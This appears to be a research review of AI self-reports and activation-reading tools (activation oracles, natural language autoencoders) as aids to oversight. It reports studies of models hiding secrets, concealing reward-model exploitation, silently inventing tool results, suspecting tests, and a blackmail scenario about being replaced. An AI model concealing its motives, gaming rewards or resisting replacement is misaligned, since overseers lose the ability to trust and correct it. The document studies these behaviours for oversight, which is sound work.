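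The researchers found no such advantage for grammar or for a simpler task about which word comes next. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but its own no better than those of similar models. For grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was weak, never exceeding 0.25, even though most models did well at both tasks.

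Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues tested models without such training, so Song and colleagues' findings do not refute theirs. But the findings do weaken the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 70B, which differ in many ways besides their access to themselves. The experiment with altered behaviour is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares a model's predictions with two versions of its own behaviour.

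Part of the dispute is over what counts as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes help to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this too weak. They imagine a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody used on her while she slept, and correctly reports a fever. Her temperature caused the report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. They would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

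In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. After writing a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the actual setting, because they were judging the sentence's style, as any reader could.

The stricter definition matters to an overseer when another model is available that is cheaper or more trustworthy. If GPT-4o can predict as well as Llama whether a hint will sway Llama, the overseer can ask GPT-4o, which has less incentive to make Llama look good. But a self-report can be useful without privileged access. A reader can learn from an accurate explanation that the professor's opinion influenced the answer, even if another model could have worked that out.

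### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a different kind of self-report, called a "confession". After answering, the model writes a separate report on how it behaved, which is rewarded only for honesty. Under an ordinary reward, admitting a shortcut can make an answer look worse, so training may teach the model to hide shortcuts. Because the confession is rewarded separately, admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's reward for the task.

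This removes one incentive to conceal, but somebody still has to judge whether a confession is honest, so Friedl and colleagues' theorems about mistaken evaluators apply too.

A model also can't admit to a fault that it doesn't recognize as one. A model that follows "Hint: B" may treat the line as helpful information from the user and can then honestly report that it did nothing wrong. A model that writes faulty code without noticing the bug can also honestly report no fault. Readers can't tell these reports from those of a model that is hiding a fault, so confessions are more informative when they admit a fault than when they report none.

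Training based on changes to the input avoids this difficulty. Cheah and colleagues reward a model for mentioning a teacher's opinion if that opinion changed the answer, whether or not the model would classify relying on a teacher as improper. However, their method needs a factor that researchers can insert or remove. They can't remove a habit of taking shortcuts by editing the prompt, though a model might still report such a habit in a confession.

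### Learning to disclose or learning the test

Plunkett and colleagues hope that if training improves self-reports across many subjects, we could also use that training where we can't independently check the reports. This would require models to learn a general rule, such as "mention whatever changed your answer". They might instead learn which factors researchers tend to test and mention those, much as a human simulator learns what its evaluator will believe.

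Doi and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results and check the words their models named for signs of it. After training on sentiment, the 13B model named words such as "hate" and "not" for sentiment, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news topics. They take this as a sign that the model was not applying one fixed habit. It does rule out the simplest habit, naming emotional words whatever the task. But a person who had never seen the model would probably pick the same words, so we can't tell from the list whether the model was reporting its own influences or guessing which words usually matter.

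Cheah and colleagues' two kinds of insertion allow a better test. A model that had learned the general rule from random words should also mention a teacher's opinion when that opinion changes its answer. They report that Llama did this to some extent, with a correlation of 0.178, and suggest that it had learned part of an abstract rule. But in their results table, that figure is for the opposite case, a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. The figure for the transfer they describe is 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction on the trained tasks.

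Current evidence that this training transfers is stronger for new questions than for new kinds of influence. After Qwen was trained to disclose opinions, it reliably disclosed them in its explanations on unfamiliar tasks. When it was trained only on random words, an explanation that mentioned no opinion gave almost no indication of whether one had influenced its answer.

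## Translating activations into text

A model that explains its own answers can leave out an influence it never learned to mention. An overseer with access to the model's activations can instead train a second model to describe them. An activation oracle learns to do this from questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by writing descriptions that let a partner model rebuild the activation.

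### Learning from questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and train it to answer questions about the target's activations. Suppose an auditor has three activations from a model that was reading a film review and wants to know whether the review was positive. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders:

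h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the same oracle can process activations of very different lengths. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

The training set has about a million examples. Some use activations from conversations in which the target was told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone. Others turn existing datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, so these examples can be made from any text.

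Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. It can't have copied the word from the prompt, because the word doesn't appear there. In another task, a Llama model follows a coded instruction that it must not reveal. The oracle scored 59% on this task, and the best earlier tool scored 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that needs no activations did better than the oracle. It starts a message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

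### Learning to rebuild the activation

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and the question can prompt a plausible guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, takes no question, and its main training needs no labels for what an activation means.

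An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation h where it would normally receive the numbers for a word, and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs a vector, AR(z), as its estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

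L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make this error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. At this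 stage, the verbalizer is imitating Claude Opus 4.5's guesses, which were made from the text without access to the activation.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². Training makes the descriptions with the highest rewards more likely and also teaches the reconstructor to turn the new descriptions back into activations. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without a warm start, it also rose while some of the text became garbled. The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or every claim in it to be true, and NLA descriptions do contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

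### Changing a planned rhyme

When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it tends to end the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model was using this plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original). They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break, a technique known as steering:

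h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The steering succeeded only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The NLA for Opus may have read the plan at a layer where the plan only partly controls the rhyme.

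Steering may also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" because the edit put that word into the description. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. Neither word names a number, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

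### Tracing a fault to training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They examined five such transcripts, each with a different reply language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

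The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is good evidence for their explanation but doesn't show that they needed an NLA to think of it. *Would this change your answer?* described the fault to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predate the NLA study, and asked for five possible causes. The correct cause was among the first three in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. For three other behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, the models' first three guesses included the published cause at least eight times out of ten. So the NLA may have been more useful for choosing between explanations than for suggesting them.

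### Detecting a suspicion of being tested

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. They counted the model as aware of being tested if a grader found a sign of this awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations.

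Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore made three changes that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved with it:

- **Tests compared with real use.** The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never voiced any suspicion. Of 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.
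- **Steering.** The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt without the announcement. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. For example, an exam question in chemistry became a message from someone working in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

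Two of these changes, using real conversations and rewriting the prompts, alter the text the model reads, so a verbalizer that merely recognised exam-like text would pass both checks. The steering result is better evidence because the prompts stayed the same, but it shows only that the NLA can detect a representation of being tested when researchers strengthen it. It doesn't show that the representation affected the model's decision. Anthropic's researchers tested for that effect in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing a similar representation.

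The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than those in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. This is partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it, so a low rate of flagged responses is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

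### Uncovering a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the NLA to an automated auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The auditor investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Those researchers first trained the model on fabricated documents describing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models.

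Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed, and the NLA didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the individual habits. The auditor did well without an NLA when it could search the documents from the model's first stage of training.

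The researchers trained this NLA on ordinary text that did not include the fabricated documents. But both of its parts began as copies of the model being investigated, so the verbalizer had already learned about the flaws. When its output mentioned them, the information might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for a secret, but it does matter for a claim about what a particular activation contains.

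### Whether the text goes beyond the input

Suppose a target model processes a sentence about the United States, and we give its activations to a reader model and ask which currency the country uses. The reader model may recover "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own training. The answer would be correct even if the target model had no information about dollars.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier evaluations of such readers. Their main example was latent interpretation tuning, a forerunner of activation oracles that trains a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. They compared it with the same kind of model answering from the original text alone.

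They also devised a control that starts from the activations. A separate model, trained on 8.8 million passages, rebuilds the input text from the activations it produced. An ordinary model then answers the question from the rebuilt text alone. If it does as well as the reader, the reader's correct answers don't show that it found anything in the activations apart from the input. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

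| Question | Reader with activations | Model with original text | Model with rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

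The reader did better on the two questions about athletes, but on average it had no advantage. These questions therefore can't show whether the reader was only recovering the input or doing more.

A more informative test is to ask the reader about something that only the target knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist. The reader, which had not learned these biographies, scored zero on all six attributes. They then trained the reader on the biographies and paired it with a target that had not learned them. A faithful reader should score zero here, since the target had nothing to report, but this one gave the answers from the biographies in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute.

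These experiments used small models and did not include activation oracles or NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which have more varied training, can recover biographical facts that researchers trained into a target model and left out of the prompt. Together with the Taboo results, this suggests that readers can sometimes recover information that is not in the input. But a correct answer is convincing evidence of this only if neither the input nor the reader's own knowledge could have supplied it.

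In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model represents but can't state when asked. They had Qwen3-8B infer the age of a blog's author, the period a book was written in, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not work out from the text.

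A stronger model could work it out, however. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. Some of Qwen's gain may also have come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, since the verbalizer first learned to imitate Sonnet's notes on other texts. An overseer who already has a stronger model to read the conversation may therefore learn little from the descriptions about anything that model could infer from the conversation.

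### What an oracle can learn not to report

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a suspect model's activations made it worse at reading that model, contrary to what an auditor might expect. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on activations from each version, using the same questions and answers for every oracle.

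In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen, which had no secret, named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret 35% of the time. The failure was specific to the word: when Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

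The oracle did not name the secret word, but probes could identify it from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. When the researchers removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word partly recovered. They did not identify the exact cause. One possibility is that the secret left a trace in nearly all of the training activations but was hardly ever relevant to the answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

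The study covers one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller when the secret-keeping models had learned to refuse questions about the word. Starting an oracle from the suspect model doesn't always cause this problem, as the NLA in Anthropic's audit shows. Still, an auditor can't conclude that a concept is absent because an oracle doesn't mention it, and it may be worth also using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model.

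### Predicting the effect of an edit

A secret that researchers plant, like the concepts Lindsey injected, is out of place in the conversation, so an auditor can look for something anomalous. Ordinary mistakes are often caused by something in the prompt, which the auditor can already see, along with many other things that might have caused them.

*Would this change your answer?* tests readers on mistakes of this kind. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. The parameter names had misled it; when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

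An automated investigator found such behaviours in real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. This produced 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often Gemma showed a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the others, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

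None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. AUROC fell by 0.005 with the oracle, 0.012 with the NLA and 0.005 with the sparse autoencoder, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions, and with larger or smaller limits on tool use. Opus used the tools' output, which sometimes led it to the right answer but was misleading or lacked the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

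The NLA's output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Opus had to infer the connection, much as it would from the transcript.

This test covers only causes that someone can isolate by editing a prompt, and an overseer could check those by running the edited prompt. Tools that read activations might be more useful where no such edit exists, as with an unspoken suspicion of being tested. The researchers still regard the result as a bad sign for those harder cases. They suggest that current tools may fail to extract the causal connection from the activations, or that the activations may not contain it. If the activations don't contain it, an overseer would need to examine the model's weights or circuits.

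Bazzani and Mossing's results are consistent with the second possibility. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. In 438 cases, the misplaced square caused Qwen's wrong answer, and in another 438, Qwen gave the same wrong answer even without the square. A judge read an NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced Qwen. The judge's estimates improved over the first 100 rounds of NLA training but not after that, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA's design substantially improved them.

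They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, such as whether it would have chosen Saturn without the hint.

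## Whether rebuilding an activation shows that its explanation is true

An overseer usually has no independent record of what an activation contains, so they cannot directly check whether a description of it is true. An NLA offers an indirect test, in which a partner model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. However, a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original does not necessarily mean that the description is true.

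Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not follow. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but a text can do that without describing the activation correctly. We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

1. The reconstructor sees only the description. If it rebuilds many different activations accurately, the descriptions must vary with the activations.
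2. Descriptions can vary with the activations whether or not they are true. The reconstructor needs only a regular connection between text and activation.
3. The reward compares the rebuilt activation with the original and never compares the text with the facts. Two descriptions that lead to the same rebuilt activation get the same reconstruction reward, even if one is true and the other false.
4. A high score therefore shows that a description identifies its activation, but not that each of its claims is true.

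### A code made of false sentences

Here is an invented NLA for a model that reads only four kinds of text. Each activation is a single number, to keep the example simple.

| Text the model read | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | "a court ruling" | 1 |
| Court ruling | 2 | "a match report" | 2 |
| Match report | 3 | "a love letter" | 3 |
| Love letter | 4 | "a recipe" | 4 |

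The verbalizer describes each activation wrongly but consistently, so the reconstructor can learn that "a court ruling" stands for activation 1. The reconstruction error is zero and the FVE is 1, although all four descriptions are false.

False claims can also persist because the reconstructor doesn't use them. For example, the verbalizer might correctly write "a recipe" but add "from a Portuguese cookbook" when the text mentions no cookbook. If the addition doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score stays the same.

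A text can even be accurate and score well without revealing anything about what the model did. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild Qwen3-8B's activations from only the last 12 tokens the model had read, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer that quoted those tokens would be accurate, but an overseer who already had the prompt would learn nothing from it.

Real NLAs have some protection against arbitrary codes. Both parts start as language models that already associate the word "recipe" with recipes, and a penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style. So the argument shows only that false descriptions can score well, and researchers have to measure how often real NLAs produce false descriptions.

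### How often the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and checked them against the text. The text supported about 64% of the claims about its theme, but only 28% of those that named an entity and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA might correctly give the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty, then name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions.

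They also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to check facts, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy in individual descriptions, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. This suggests that the reconstructor gets useful information from some false claims, as it does from the invented code.

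The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though longer training might be expected to remove false claims if true ones help more.

All these figures are for claims about the input, and there are no comparable figures for claims about what a model believes or plans. Šekrst and Geld question one of the best-supported claims of that kind, that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but a state that encoded only how artificial a prompt looked would have passed the same checks.

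### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims that a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B had made about web text. A language model changed one claim at a time and left the rest of the description alone. The quantity of interest was

grounding of a claim = score of the description − score with that claim changed

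where a score of 0 means that the rebuilt activation is no closer to the original than to an unrelated one, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold.

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, yet at a threshold of 0.05 only 2.1% of the claims were grounded. Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10 gave 4.2% and 1.6%. Dingeto also changed whole descriptions to see what the score did depend on:

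| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Blank out function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Blank out content words | 4% |

The score stays high when the explanation is reworded but falls when its subject matter is removed, so it seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

The 2% figure doesn't measure how many claims are true, because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction. It is also a lower bound, because in a control, Dingeto's method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, but this correction is crude, since the method may be even less sensitive to details than to topics.

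Dingeto is more confident in the contrast between topics and details. After correction for chance, probes on single activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general topic with about 18%. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation, or present in a form that these probes can't read. A verbalizer trained to write detailed descriptions would then have to guess them.

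Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims raised the reward, but the audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that changed how the reward counted them. Dingeto prefers to train the target model itself so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations.

### Private codes

Dingeto also found codes much like the invented one in small models trained from scratch on stories made from a template. Dingeto knew exactly what each activation in these models could contain. In all five runs of standard NLA training, the reconstruction came to depend on false words.

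In one story, a character called Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11, so the reconstructor was using both words. Changing her name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01.

To find out whether the code was private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had not trained with this verbalizer. Where there had been codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, because the second reconstructor had never learned them. True claims that had been grounded generally remained so.

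A similar pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that Dingeto checked in its descriptions, but only 6% of them were true.

Released NLAs for larger models show little sign of private wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, FVE fell only slightly. It fell much further when they removed contradictions or cut the text to two or three sentences, but those changes also removed information.

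Denamganaï took an NLA's descriptions of activations from 60 conversations and had a model that wasn't part of the NLA reword them. A typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation by 2.1% of the distance to the one for a different conversation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. About 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 25% of that distance, and a reader could not have told from the text which ones these were.

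These tests can miss a code based on the meaning of the words. In the invented example, the reconstructor might still rebuild the activation for a recipe even if we paraphrased "a court ruling" as "a judge's decision".

Trying a different reconstructor is a better test, and Denamganaï cites one such test by Anurin on released NLAs. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, but the swap lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Differences between the models may explain some or all of this loss. The descriptions still contain a good deal that another model's reconstructor can use, but the test doesn't show whether the rest includes a code that only the original pair shares.

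### Starting from false descriptions

If the reconstruction reward favoured truth strongly enough, an NLA that started out writing falsehoods would learn to stop. Denamganaï describes an experiment that tested this by changing only the warm start of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. One version learned from descriptions in which Claude tried to be accurate. The other learned from descriptions in which Claude tried to make every statement false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text:

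| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate while its FVE rose.

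The false descriptions probably worked because they still contained some correct information about the text. Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when it got everything else wrong, and its errors stayed close to the subject. For a text about Latin American textile art, for example, it claimed that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages, which is wrong but still indicates a traditional craft.

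Training removed falsehoods that didn't help the reconstructor. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 rounds. The sentence took up space in a description of limited length and was the same for every activation. A false detail that varies with the text can still help identify that text.

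The experiment used one small model, a small training set and an automated judge. Claims by the NLA for Opus 4.6 were true far more often, so error rates this high may not occur in larger models. But that NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61. The studies used different texts and judges, so we can't compare them closely, but they give no reason to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

### Telling a true account from a false one

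An overseer may have two accounts of the same activation and need to know which is true. In a draft paper, Denamganaï points out that NLA training never involves this choice, because it scores each description against a single activation without comparing it with competing descriptions.

To test how well an NLA distinguishes a true account of an activation from rival accounts, Denamganaï used activations from 40 conversations and treated the NLA's own description of each activation as the true account. The reconstructor rebuilt each activation from this account and from each of up to eight rivals. A comparison counted as correct if the true account produced an activation closer to the original than the rival did.

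The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations and 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim changed. The second result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes the 50% expected from guessing.

One of the altered copies introduced a falsehood by changing only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, such a change increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased it much more, by 1.78 degrees.

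In one respect the test was generous, because the reconstructor's output was compared with the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret. But it also assumed that the NLA's original description was true, as Denamganaï acknowledges. Dingeto's judge rated about 75% of the claims in a random sample of descriptions false. If the original claim is false too, there is no true account to choose, and even a perfect judge would win only half the time. Suppose that only a quarter of the original claims were true. A perfect judge would then win

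0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

of the comparisons, about the same as the reconstructor did. So the test can't tell us whether the reconstructor is insensitive to truth or whether the descriptions contained too little truth for it to detect. An overseer would have trouble relying on the NLA in either case.

Every altered claim was also about the conversation, so an overseer could have checked it by reading the conversation. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model intended, and true and false claims of that kind might be easier or harder to tell apart.

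### Using descriptions that are often wrong

Anthropic's researchers recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared in several descriptions were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the ten descriptions are not independent, because the same verbalizer wrote them all from neighbouring activations. If it consistently misreads something, the mistake will recur too. An overseer can also usually find the theme of a text by reading it. Reading the text wouldn't reveal a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, but the accuracy figures don't cover that theme.

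The researchers also use NLAs to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and the graph supported it. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't settle whether the model planned to deceive.

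If an auditor can check a description with a separate test, a false one may only waste some time. The risk is greater for claims about intentions, because there may be no separate test.

A group of descriptions can also be useful even if many of its individual claims are wrong. In Bazzani and Mossing's test of latent knowledge, Qwen3-8B did better with an NLA's descriptions than with the text, after the researchers had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen received descriptions of four to eight activations from each document, so a clue in one description could make up for errors in another.

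Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "fake wallet audit results", and only about 1% of its descriptions of honest passages raised a false alarm. Detecting invented results is closer to what an overseer needs than identifying the topic of a prompt. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLA designs.

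### Rewarding accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims. After 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, they trained their NLAs for another 50 with an added reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 by checking its claims against the text and against several possible continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLAs became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

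Using an accuracy reward throughout training worked less well, because it reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained for accuracy from the start described the setting only as probably a university.

Opus had instructions to ignore any claim it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. The reward therefore improves the claims that an overseer could verify by reading the prompt, and we don't know whether it also improves the others. A reader who notices that an NLA has misquoted the prompt has reason to doubt its claims about the model's intentions. Accuracy training might remove these visible mistakes while leaving the claims about intentions just as unreliable.

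Training for longer in the ordinary way does not solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs and found that scores on all their tests rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and scores for recovering secret words and injected concepts mostly kept rising. But the descriptions became less likely to include a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to indicate when a book was written.

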